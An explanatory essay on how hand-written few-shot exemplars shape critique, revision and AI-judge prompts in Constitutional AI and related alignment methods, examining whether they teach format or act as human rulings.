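# Hand-written few-shot exemplars in critique, revision and AI-judge prompts

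## How critique, revision and judge prompts work, and where the exemplars go

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. To turn one into an assistant, developers train it further, which requires judgments about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make these judgments by comparing pairs of answers, usually tens of thousands of pairs, and the developers train the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. In Constitutional AI, a model does much of this work. The developers write a short list of principles, the constitution, and a model uses it to criticise, rewrite and compare answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022).

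Besides the principles, the prompt (the text that researchers give a model as input) often includes a few worked examples at the start, called exemplars or demonstrations. An exemplar might be a conversation with a finished critique and a rewritten answer, or two answers with a verdict on which is better. Exemplars are short, and many descriptions of the method leave them out, but each one shows the model how somebody decided a particular case before it handles the next one.

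### In-context learning

Exemplars work through in-context learning, in which a model's behaviour changes in response to its prompt while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this ability in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and their terms are still used. A few-shot prompt contains several examples of a task, each with its completion, followed by an unfinished case for the model to complete. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. In fine-tuning, the older alternative, developers change the weights, typically using thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

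The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short example prompt that pairs "the sea" with "la mer" and "the window" with "la fenetre", then ends at "cheese". The intended answer is "fromage", although the prompt never mentions French or translation.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, put the idea into a formula. Let $x$ be the new case and $y_j$ one of the possible answers. The model $\mathcal{M}$ also receives a context $C$, made up of an optional instruction $I$ and $k$ exemplars:

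$$C = \{I,\ s(x_1, y_1),\ \ldots,\ s(x_k, y_k)\}, \qquad P(y_j \mid x) = f_{\mathcal{M}}(y_j, C, x)$$

Here $s$ is the template that turns a case and its answer into text, $f_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the score the model gives, and the prediction is the answer with the highest score. The instruction and the exemplars are both in the set $C$, so the answer depends on the text of both. The formula does not treat the instruction as a rule and the exemplars as illustrations of it. Dong and colleagues add that results are sensitive to which exemplars a researcher picks and to their order.

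It is less clear what a model takes from exemplars. Brown and colleagues remarked, with human workers in mind, that without examples it can be difficult to convey "the content or format of a task". Much of the disagreement about exemplars in alignment training is about which of the two the model picks up. Brown and colleagues also left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it met in training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the mechanism as still largely unknown but offer a partial account. They show mathematically that one transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times, gives the same output with a context as it would without the context but with slightly different weights. If that carries over to whole models, a handful of exemplars acts like a small, temporary round of training.

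### Stage one: critique and revision

Constitutional AI has two stages. The first starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it complies with almost any request. The researchers give it red-team prompts, which are messages written to draw out harmful answers. In Bai and colleagues' example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant agrees and recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (a fabricated name).

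The researchers then append a fixed critique request, which asks the model to identify specific ways in which its last answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. The researchers next append a fixed revision request, which asks the model to rewrite the answer without any such content. In its new answer, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble. Finally, the researchers join the original question to the revised answer and drop everything in between.

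The result has the same form as the starting point, a question with an answer, so the procedure can be repeated. Bai and colleagues ran it four times on each red-team prompt. For each round they drew a principle at random, which at this stage means a critique request and its matching revision request. The draw can affect the revision. In another of their examples, about stealing from a grocery store, the first revision already contains a refusal and a suggestion to try food banks. The fourth-round critique is that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the last revision simply states that stealing is wrong. One of the 16 principles concerns suitability for children.

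Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, on the revisions from all four rounds. They included ordinary helpful answers in the training data to keep the model useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, skipping the critiques made no noticeable difference to the revisions' harmlessness scores, but the researchers kept the step because it may give some view of the model's reasoning.

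Exemplars were added to this stage because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse. These exemplars were finished critiques and revisions, all in the same format, placed in the prompt before the live case.

### Stage two: the AI judge

In the second stage, the model from stage one writes two answers to each red-team prompt, and a second model, the AI judge, picks the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues call this judge the feedback model. They print its prompt with placeholders for the answers, so the two answers used here for the wifi case are invented. Answer A explains why breaking into the network is wrong and suggests asking the neighbour for the password, while answer B is a curt refusal.

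The judge's prompt contains the conversation, one randomly drawn principle, and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One of the principles is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers record the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text. The exemplars come before all of this, in the same layout. Each has a conversation and two answers written in advance, and its own randomly drawn principle.

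Bai and colleagues also tried a judge that reasons in writing before it chooses. Its exemplars are longer because each includes hand-written reasoning that leads to a choice. The principle in each exemplar varies from prompt to prompt, but the reasoning and the choice stay the same.

The table gives the order of the parts in each prompt, from top to bottom.

| | Critique prompt | Revision prompt | Judge prompt | Judge prompt with reasoning |
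|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | **Exemplars**: conversations with finished critiques and revisions | **Exemplars**: the same | **Exemplars**: conversations, each with a principle, two answers and a choice | **Exemplars**: the same parts, plus written reasoning before the choice |
| Then | The live conversation, ending in the answer at issue | The live conversation, the critique request and the model's critique | The live conversation and one principle | The live conversation and one principle |
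| Last | The critique request | The revision request | Answers A and B, then "The answer is:" | Answers A and B, then a cue to think step by step |
| The model supplies | A critique | A new answer | A probability for each option | Reasoning, then a choice |

The judge's verdict is the AI label. Write $c$ for the principle, $E$ for the exemplars, $x$ for the conversation, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the two answers. The label is then the probability of option A, normalised so that the two options add up to one:

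$$p_A = \frac{P(\mathrm{A} \mid c, E, x, y_A, y_B)}{P(\mathrm{A} \mid c, E, x, y_A, y_B) + P(\mathrm{B} \mid c, E, x, y_A, y_B)}$$

Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.45 and "B" 0.15, with the rest spread over other continuations. The soft label for A is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, while a hard label would be 1 because A won. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones when the judge didn't write out its reasoning. Written reasoning tends to push the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so for that version they moved the labels back towards 0.5.

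The exemplars $E$ are thus an input to every label, just as the principle is. They include the layout, the choice of cases, the verdict on each case, and the label balance, which is the proportion of each verdict among the exemplars. If A is the right choice in five of six exemplars, the model may pick up an unintended bias towards A. When researchers select exemplars from a larger pool, a different selection can produce different labels for the same answers.

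The researchers use the labels to train a preference model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the Google study *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe this step for soft labels. Training adjusts the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ so that $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$ comes close to $p_A$. A label of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores, and a label of 0.95 to a gap of about 2.9. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage, the exemplars can influence the assistant only through the labels and then these scores. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers judged the finished assistants more harmless than those trained with human feedback on harm.

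The judge's prompt in Lee and colleagues has the same build, in four parts: an introduction with instructions, exemplars, the case to label, and a closing cue. They mark the exemplars as optional, which makes it possible to compare labels with and without them, and they chose theirs by hand to cover a range of topics. They also define the usual yardstick, agreement with humans. Over $D$ comparisons it is

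$$z = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_j P^{AI}_{i,j} = p^H_i\right]$$

or, in words, the share of cases in which the answer the judge finds more probable is also the one a person preferred. The measure is coarse. If a new set of exemplars moves a label from 0.95 to 0.55, agreement stays exactly where it was, although the gap that the preference model has to learn shrinks from about 2.9 to 0.2.

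### The numbers, and what counts as human oversight

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for each stage. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 red-team prompts, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335 from a few-shot prompt. Four rounds of revision on each prompt produced 731,324 revisions. In the second stage, each prompt yielded one AI comparison, for a total of 182,831 AI labels.

An appendix to the paper has five exemplars for critique and revision, six for the judge that reasons, and none for the judge that answers directly. The five critique and revision exemplars were used for 731,324 revisions. Bai and colleagues observe in a footnote that the principles contain so little information that it is "worth studying these bits carefully". The same argument applies to the eleven exemplars, each of which is longer than any principle on either list.

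The paper describes what people contributed in two ways. In the abstract, Bai and colleagues write that the "only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles". In section 1.2, they write that human supervision will come entirely from a set of principles "along with a small number of examples used for few-shot prompting", and that "together these principles form the constitution". They seem to count the examples as part of the constitution here, though the wording is loose, and elsewhere in the introduction a constitution is just a short list of principles or instructions. Section 1.2 describes the prompts more accurately. Neither account includes the 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness that also went into the preference model, or the red-team prompts people wrote.

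Later accounts mostly follow the abstract. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2023), a post for general readers, mentions "a few examples of the process" in the first stage but only principles in the second, where the paper also uses exemplars. The abstract of *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, also from Anthropic, describes feedback from models "conditioned only on a list of written principles". In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a current textbook, Lambert formalises the method with symbols for the principles, the prompt and the answers, but not for the exemplars ($E$).

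Some recent prompts contain no exemplars. The critique and revision templates in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) consist of instructions and slots for material such as the principle and the answer. A prompt in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), which has a model decide whether to keep or revise an answer, has blank output forms where a 2022 prompt would have had exemplars. Lambert notes that judges now more commonly explain their reasoning and then choose, whereas with earlier judges researchers compared the probabilities of A and B. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its constitution, which had been a list, with a long document that explains the reasons behind the values it sets out. Claude, the company's model, uses that document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic's public model summaries (2026) state that training aims at the values in the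 constitution, but they don't describe the prompts.

There are three views of the exemplars' role. The first is that they show the model the format of a critique or verdict, while the principles determine its content. The second is that they are human rulings on cases, which the model extends to new cases much as a court extends precedents. The third is that they are becoming unnecessary, because capable models can apply written principles without them.

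## The view that exemplars only teach the format

On this view, exemplars solve a technical problem. A language model asked for a critique or a verdict can respond in several ways, some of them useless, and finished examples steer it away from those. A different set of cases would have worked just as well.

### Keeping the model in its role

Bai and colleagues' reason for using critique and revision exemplars fits this view. They used them because the model mixed up the two tasks, becoming "confused about its point of view". The confusion is understandable, since the revision prompt already contains a finished critique, and in the wifi example the two requests list the same seven kinds of bad content. Repeating the layout is a sensible way to keep the roles separate, and almost any harmful request could have served as the example.

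That rationale applies only to the first stage. For the judge that reasons in writing, Bai and colleagues say only that prompts asking for reasoning typically include hand-written exemplars.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, met a similar problem with its own version of the method, described in *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024). Its researchers write that the constitution is in principle all they need to supply, but in practice the revisions could begin with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", so they added exemplars. Because the revisions become training data, an assistant trained on these phrases might greet users with a remark about a revision they never asked for.

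The researchers copied Anthropic's constitution but replaced its exemplars because "the underlying models are quite different". This is strong practical support for the format view, because they treated the principles as reusable across models and the exemplars as a way to adapt to a particular model. They write that they decided to "generate" the new exemplars, so a model may have drafted them.

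They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model with few safeguards, to write the critiques and revisions. They took about 42,600 red-team prompts from Anthropic's public data and used half for fine-tuning on the revisions. The other half became preference pairs, with each revision ranked above the original answer, so the recipe needed no AI judge. The trained model avoided undesirable content on all ten test prompts, while a baseline without the constitutional data did so on five. With a jailbreak added (a text meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards), the trained model avoided it on five prompts and the baseline on one. Helpfulness did not fall. Adding some of the constitutional data to the fine-tuning mix raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that a model grades out of ten, from about 6.25 to 6.38. The ten-prompt test is very small, and it compares the whole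 recipe with no recipe, so it cannot show how much the exemplars contributed.

### Feedback without training

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used the same loop of criticism and rewriting to improve answers on the spot, with no training afterwards. One model $\mathcal{M}$ writes a draft $y_0$ for an input $x$, comments on it, and rewrites it in the light of all earlier drafts and comments:

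$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \ldots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

The sign $\|$ joins pieces of text. Each exemplar in the prompt $p_{\text{fb}}$ has an input, an output and feedback on that output, and those in $p_{\text{refine}}$ also include an improved output. Madaan and colleagues ran up to four rounds of feedback and revision on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and results improved by about 20 percentage points on average. In dialogue, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined reply to its first draft 74.6% of the time. In maths, GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%.

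The failures fit the format view well. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, could not reliably produce feedback in the required form. When the researchers gave it ready-made feedback, it often repeated its old answer or invented a conversation, which looks much like the role confusion at Anthropic. Exemplars had taught the stronger models what feedback looks like, but these models still had to find the errors themselves, and they made mistakes of substance. In maths, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in maths and code. In 94% of them the feedback had located the error wrongly or suggested an unsuitable fix, and in only 6% the model had botched the rewrite.

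Madaan and colleagues describe their method as relying on "supervision present in the few-shot examples". In their dialogue prompts, six exemplars grade replies on ten qualities, including safety, with up to three points for each. One reply about table tennis gets 3 for safety, 1 for informativeness and 20 out of 30 overall. These scores convey a standard as well as a format, because somebody had to decide how uninformative a reply must be to earn a 1. The exemplars also demonstrate feedback that is specific and suggests an action. When the researchers had ChatGPT give generic feedback instead, its score for reversing a review's sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2.

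### Alignment as style

The most ambitious argument for the view is about alignment training as a whole. If such training mainly teaches a model to sound like an assistant, then a few exemplars that sound like one should have much of the same effect. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested both the premise and the prediction in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

Lin and colleagues first compared pretrained (base) models with versions of the same models tuned as assistants. They had the tuned model write an answer. For each token (a word or part of one) in it, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. For Llama-2-7B, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words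 like "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry", while facts mostly came from tokens on which the two models agreed. Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users.

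Lin and colleagues then built URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt for base models. It has a short list of rules for a helpful and harmless assistant, followed by three exemplars in a friendly, well-organised style. On 1,000 test questions, which OpenAI's models graded from 1 to 5, Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with this prompt, and Meta's tuned version averaged 4.67. Mistral-7B also beat its tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44, but the weaker Llama-2-7B scored lower than its tuned version, 4.33 to 4.47.

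Two further results fit the format view especially well. A different set of three exemplars left Mistral's average almost unchanged, at 4.64. Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 for safety with the rules and a single exemplar, a harmless question about renewable energy, compared with 1.50 with neither. That exemplar contains no ruling on a harmful request, so it could have supplied the layout and tone while the written rules supplied the values, as the format view holds.

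Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, took the URIAL prompt apart to see which pieces did the work. They separated the layout (the markers for question and answer) from the rules and the exemplars, and tested the combinations on Llama-2 base models. These are the safety scores, again out of 5:

| Prompt contains | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three parts | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
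| Layout only | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Layout and rules | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| Layout and exemplars | 4.75 | 4.81 | 4.97 |
| All three | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

Layout alone made all three models less safe, presumably because they now answered harmful questions instead of rambling. Exemplars without written rules brought the models close to the top score and helped more than the rules did. So the exemplars taught the models more than layout, and in this prompt they could largely replace the rules. Huang and colleagues also kept the three questions but replaced the answers with ones written by GPT-4. The two smaller models did worse with the new answers and the largest mostly did better, so the exemplars seem less interchangeable than Lin and colleagues' single swap suggested.

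### What counts as style

The content of the three exemplars shows how this could happen. In one, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant refuses, offers sympathy and advises going to the authorities. In another, the user plays a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The assistant lists lawful techniques, including silence as a form of pressure, and warns that intimidation and coercion are illegal. These two exemplars show what an assistant should do in a morally difficult case, although Lin and colleagues call all three stylistic.

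The main objection to the format view is that an exemplar can't show the form of a verdict without containing one. Hugging Face needed a revision that began without a preamble, and the one it published is about a user who wants to prank their boss. The critique finds harm in the suggested pranks and possible harm in the request itself, and the revision warns the user against the prank without offering a harmless alternative. A revision that suggested a good-natured prank would have had the same format.

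How an assistant refuses is also a choice about values. Anthropic's earlier assistant tended to give evasive replies because crowdworkers rewarded them. Bai and colleagues considered this a fault, so they set out to train an assistant that explains its objections, and they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Lin and colleagues made a similar choice when they decided not to use a plain "Sorry, I cannot answer this" for the torture question. Hugging Face also made a sarcastic version of its exemplars.

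The same difficulty affects the count of tokens. "Sorry" and "cannot" pass as style because they are short, common words without factual content, but at the start of an answer they can determine whether the user gets help. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes experiments in which a few stylistic tokens were enough to steer a base model into the narrow range of outputs typical of aligned models. Its example of such a token is "Sure", but starting an answer with that word largely determines whether the model complies with a request for help with a break-in.

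Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of alignment is superficial. They froze a Llama-2 base model except for its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of token, and trained that layer to imitate the tuned version. This recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of that in maths. They conclude that style is a large part of alignment but "not the whole story". The safety result seems to support the format view for a constitution, which is largely about harm, but it shows only that refusing is easy to add to a model. The safety test consisted of harmful questions, so a model that refused everything would have passed, and the test did not measure whether a model knew when to refuse.

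Another comparison in the same study suggests the opposite. Chen and colleagues also tested Zhou and colleagues' method of fine-tuning a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. The 7B model became slightly better at maths and truthfulness, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 66% to 84%. With the URIAL prompt instead, the rate fell to 7%. The methods differ in more than their examples, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a model can evidently learn to answer questions like an assistant without learning to refuse harmful requests.

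### How the argument has fared since

Outside safety, URIAL has done less well in later tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran it on MT-Bench in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*. With URIAL, Llama-2-70B scored 7.11, close to its tuned version's 7.20, but the newer Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 against its tuned version's 8.74. Some of URIAL's success also came from the settings for picking each next token. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 without exemplars and 7.00 with URIAL's prompt.

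Zhao and colleagues then gave the exemplars wrong answers. On the first question of each MT-Bench conversation, Mistral scored 6.99 with the correct answers and 6.52 with no exemplars. Answers borrowed from other questions of the same type, which kept the style and lost the content, brought it down to 6.24. Answers from a different type of question, wrong in style as well, brought it down to 4.13. Style mattered most, as Lin and colleagues would expect, but content mattered too. (Earlier experiments on classification had found that random labels in the exemplars did little harm.)

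The hypothesis itself was vague enough for both sides to claim evidence. Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert pointed to tasks on which models keep improving with much more training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that can be measured. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they ask for the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score with the model's help:

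$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Adaptation is superficial if this length is small for tasks that would otherwise need a very long program. For some tasks they found 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. This is good evidence that adapting a model takes little information, but a little information can still change a model's behavior a great deal. The choice between refusing and complying takes only one bit to specify, and URIAL's 671 words could specify several such choices.

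### What the view predicts

A defender of the format view can accept that every exemplar contains a verdict but argue that the model doesn't use it. The AI judge provides a clean test of this claim. Suppose again that the judge gives option A a probability of 0.45 and option B 0.15, for a label of 0.75. If the exemplars only taught the judge to answer with a letter, they would raise both probabilities in proportion, perhaps to 0.66 and 0.22, and the label would still be 0.75.

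Now take two sets of exemplars, $E$ and $E'$, with the same layout, the same conversations and the same number of As and Bs. In $E$ the better answer is always the refusal that explains itself, and in $E'$ it is always the curt one. With the principle $c$ held fixed, the format view predicts

$$p_A(c, E, x, y_A, y_B) \approx p_A(c, E', x, y_A, y_B)$$

for the wifi case and nearly every other. If the model treats exemplars as rulings, the label for the explained refusal should drop under $E'$, possibly below 0.5.

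Lin and colleagues' swap of exemplars was a much milder test. Mistral's safety score was 4.92 before the swap and 4.93 after, so there is no sign that the new set changed how the model handled harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues did supply wrong answers, but these were answers to other questions, and they measured the quality of a model's own replies, not its verdicts on someone else's.

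## What the published exemplars decide, and the view that they are human rulings

The exemplars can be seen as human rulings because somebody at Anthropic decided what was wrong with an answer, or which of two answers was better, and wrote down the decision with a reason. If those decisions guide the model, they give practical meaning to broad words such as "harmful" and "ethical". Bai and colleagues published all eleven exemplars, so readers can check how much of each decision already follows from the principles.

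### Critique and revision: when to step in

Four of the five critique and revision exemplars concern harm. All four use the same critique request, which is for the model to identify specific ways the assistant's answer is harmful and to point out potential harm in the user's messages.

In the arson exemplar, a user wants help burning down their own house for the insurance money. The assistant suggests several methods, then advises against it because arson is a serious crime. According to the critique, the warning doesn't make up for the help because it is an afterthought and leaves out the physical danger. The revision contains only an apology for having agreed and the same warning, which still leaves out the physical danger. Neither the critique nor the revision mentions insurance fraud.

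Another user asks whether it is necessary to ask for sexual consent every time. The assistant replies that asking is ideal but not strictly necessary if a partner has given ongoing consent through words, body language or other cues. The critique rejects this qualification because the answer is "definitely always yes", and the revision removes the qualification. People who agree that an assistant should avoid harm still disagree about whether consent has to be explicit on each occasion, so the exemplar adopts one answer to a question that the word "harmful" does not settle. The critique also faults the assistant for not adding a point about minors, which the user hadn't raised, but the revision doesn't add one either.

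The other two answers stay as they were. In one, a user plans to set fire to their boss's car after being fired, and the assistant calls this a very bad idea and suggests a lawyer or a new job. The critique is positive, and the revision repeats the answer word for word. The answer to a user who complains that poor people on welfare are self-entitled and lazy also gets a positive critique and is repeated word for word.

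These two exemplars correct a literal reading of the written request, which calls for the ways in which the answer is harmful without first asking whether it is. Four of the 16 critique requests on Bai and colleagues' list go further and call for the strongest argument against the answer. A critic that took such requests literally would always find fault. The exemplars show that it may approve the answer instead. They also indicate where the threshold lies, since help followed by a warning needs rewriting but a clear refusal with a sensible alternative does not. "No change" is partly just one more format, as a defender of the format view could argue, but the exemplars also show which answers qualify for it.

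In the grocery theft example, the model used this option when its second critique described the first revision as "perfect", and the second revision hardly changed it. The third critique was that much the same answer needed stronger condemnation. The model had evidently learned that it could approve an answer, though it may have learned this without exemplars, and it did not apply the threshold consistently.

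The fifth exemplar is about accuracy. Bai and colleagues say they added it as a helpfulness example for diversity, and its request, to discuss whether the answer was truthful and suitably confident, is not among the 16 on their list. The user asks about the precession of Mercury's orbit, a slow rotation of the ellipse that Newton's theory does not fully explain. The assistant hedges a correct statement about Newtonian orbits but states a doubtful date, a doubtful formula and an irrelevant theorem without hedging. The revision states the Newtonian point flatly, changes "since the 1600's" to "at least a century", replaces the formula with a vaguer description and drops the theorem. So the exemplar contains a small policy on honesty, which is to cut or blur a claim that one can't vouch for. The written request would also allow a different policy, flagging the doubt to the user.

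### Later edits to the same cases

The arson critique describes arson as very dangerous and illegal but then adds that it "should be condoned", the opposite of what the author must have meant. If the appendix reproduces the prompt as the researchers ran it, this sentence was in the prompt for every revision. The slip probably did little damage, because the ruling is clear from the rest of the critique. But it suggests that nobody read the exemplars as closely as people usually read a rule.

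LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, includes an adapted set of four exemplars. Its developers changed the rulings as well as the wording. In this set, arson "should not be condoned", and the arson revision now suggests seeing a mental health professional. The consent exemplar is almost unchanged. The developers removed both exemplars that left an answer alone. To show that a model may approve an answer, they added a sentence in the style of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character, about stealing kittens, with the verdict "No revisions needed."

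The Yoda case teaches the format as well as the two exemplars it replaced, and perhaps better because its verdict is explicit. The edit matters if exemplars are rulings, because LangChain's version has no example of a satisfactory reply to somebody who plans a crime or insults a group of people. A critic that relied on precedent would have less guidance on when a refusal is good enough.

The welfare complaint also appears in Hugging Face's sarcastic set, with a different outcome. In Anthropic's exemplar, the assistant tells the user that their view is "inherently biased and harmful", grants that some people are poor through a lack of responsibility, and argues that society should help those in need through welfare and social programs. The critique calls this answer thoughtful and harmless, and it is not revised. The exemplar therefore presents both a direct rebuke and a political position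 as acceptable, though the principles mention neither.

In Hugging Face's version, the assistant first gives a gentler answer about empathy and the many causes of poverty, and suggests that the user could argue for policy changes. The critique is mostly about the user's stereotypes, with a warning that the answer should not seem to validate them. The revision opens with "Oh honey, are you under a lot of stress?" and describes judging whole groups by stereotypes as the laziest kind of thinking.

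The comparison is not clean because the two starting answers differ. Hugging Face's revision request also calls for sarcasm, so the change of tone comes from the written principle. But the exemplar settles questions the principle leaves open. A model asked to call out "any insensitivity" could have found none in a courteous answer and left it unchanged. The exemplar shows that the model should call out the user's remark and replace a polite answer to it, and it shows how rude the replacement may be.

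### Six comparisons and their reasons

The exemplars for the judge that reasons in writing are easier to assess, because each one ends in a choice between A and B.

| Case | The two answers | Verdict and stated reason | What the principles leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's daughter has had a fight at school and won't talk | A offers to help and asks for more detail; B asks how old she is | **B**: the right approach depends on her age, while A doesn't address the question | Whether a curt but useful question beats a warm but empty one |
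| A user asks for the weakest points of the human body | Both list them; A describes more of what an attack would do | **B**: it is factual without unnecessary detail about attacking people | How much detail is too much when the question may be innocent |
| A user asks about drugs used in sexual assault | Both give the information; A adds that the practice is highly illegal | **A**: both answers are bad, but A at least mentions illegality | Which of two bad answers is less bad |
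| A user tries to switch on a Hitler persona | A adopts it and then disowns it; B declines | **B**: A is aggressively harmful, while B sets clear expectations | Very little |
| A user asks how often a politician has been accused of sexual misconduct | A correctly answers that she has not; B attributes accusations against her husband to her | **A**: it is correct and therefore more honest | Whether accuracy decides the matter under a principle about harm |
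| A user wants an essay outline on the fall of Rome, with numbered sections | A leaves its sections unnumbered; B numbers them | **B**: the quality is similar, but B follows the formatting instruction | Whether obeying a formatting instruction breaks a tie |

The correct choice is B four times and A twice, an imbalance that might itself influence a judge.

Some of these rulings gain from being read next to others. In the arson critique, a closing warning did not make harmful help acceptable. In the case about drugs, a closing warning is the reason one harmful answer beats another. There is no contradiction here: a warning makes a bad answer somewhat better but not good enough. A lawyer might extract that rule from the two decisions, and it appears nowhere in either list of principles. (The arson case is in the first-stage prompt and the drugs case in the second, so no model had both in front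 of it.)

The drugs ruling could also have been based on the amount of detail, which decided the case about the human body. The losing answer gives more information about why the drugs are hard to detect and what they do to a victim, so this reason would have produced the same verdict. The author relied on the warning instead. The two reasons lead to opposite labels for a new pair in which the answer with the warning also contains more dangerous detail.

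The reasons are not always accurate either. In the persona case, the judge's reasoning credits answer B with explaining that the user should not ask for unethical behaviour, but answer B states only that the user can't alter the assistant's personality in this way.

### The verdict stays the same when the principle changes

The reasoning and verdict in each exemplar stay fixed while the principle changes from prompt to prompt, which is the best evidence that these are rulings. The appendix shows a placeholder in place of each principle, which Bai and colleagues filled with one drawn at random from the 16.

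Suppose that the verdict in exemplar $i$ came from applying the principle $c$ to the conversation $x_i$ and its two answers. It would then be a function of the principle:

$$v_i = f(c, x_i, y_{A,i}, y_{B,i})$$

In the actual prompts $v_i$ is a constant. With independent draws there are $16^6$, or 16,777,216, ways to fill the six placeholders, and all of them have the same verdicts in the same order: B, B, A, B, A, B. The author can't have derived a verdict from the principle printed above it, because that principle was not there when the author wrote the verdict. (One sentence in the body of the paper could be read to mean that each exemplar came with its own principle, but the appendix is explicit about the substitution.)

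The author most likely chose the verdicts and wrote the reasons with "helpful, honest, and harmless" in mind, and the random principles came in later. In the case about the human body, the reasoning begins by defining "honest", "harmless" and "helpful", and then applies the definitions. Only two of the 16 principles contain all three words, and the other 14 don't contain "honest" at all. With any of those 14, the reasoning defines a word that is missing from the principle it is supposed to apply. The persona reasoning likewise includes the phrase "my goal of being helpful, honest, and harmless", whichever principle is shown.

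Many of the 16 principles are close to paraphrases of one another, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge of the first-stage list. If all 16 favour the same answer in each of the six cases, the author could safely write one verdict per case, and the exemplars add nothing to the principles.

This is convincing for the Hitler persona, because it is hard to read any principle on the list, from avoiding racism to sounding like Martin Luther King Jr., as favouring answer A. It is also fairly convincing for the cases about the human body and drugs, where the losing answer contains more material that somebody could misuse. It mostly holds for the politician, because falsely reporting accusations of a serious crime is harmful as well as inaccurate, but the stated reason in that case is honesty, which only two principles mention.

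The reply fails for the essay outline. Under one principle, the judge must compare the answers for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias and pick the less harmful. Neither outline of the fall of Rome contains any of these, and according to the exemplar's own reasoning, neither answer is harmful or dishonest. The three principles that include the word "helpful" somewhat support the numbered version, but none of the 16 mentions formatting or following instructions. A judge that applied only the principle shown would usually have to declare a tie and give a label near 0.5.

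The parenting case counts more strongly against the reply, since some principles arguably favour the losing answer. One principle is to choose the more "friendly, amiable, conscientious, and socially acceptable" response, and another is to choose the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial one. Answer A includes "I'm glad to help you", addressed to a worried parent, whereas answer B contains a question about the daughter's age but no sympathy. B is probably the better answer, but somebody had to decide that usefulness mattered more than warmth.

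The principles agree in about four of the six cases, and human judgment decides the other two. Even when the principles agree on a verdict, they don't give the reason for it, which the judge also sees.

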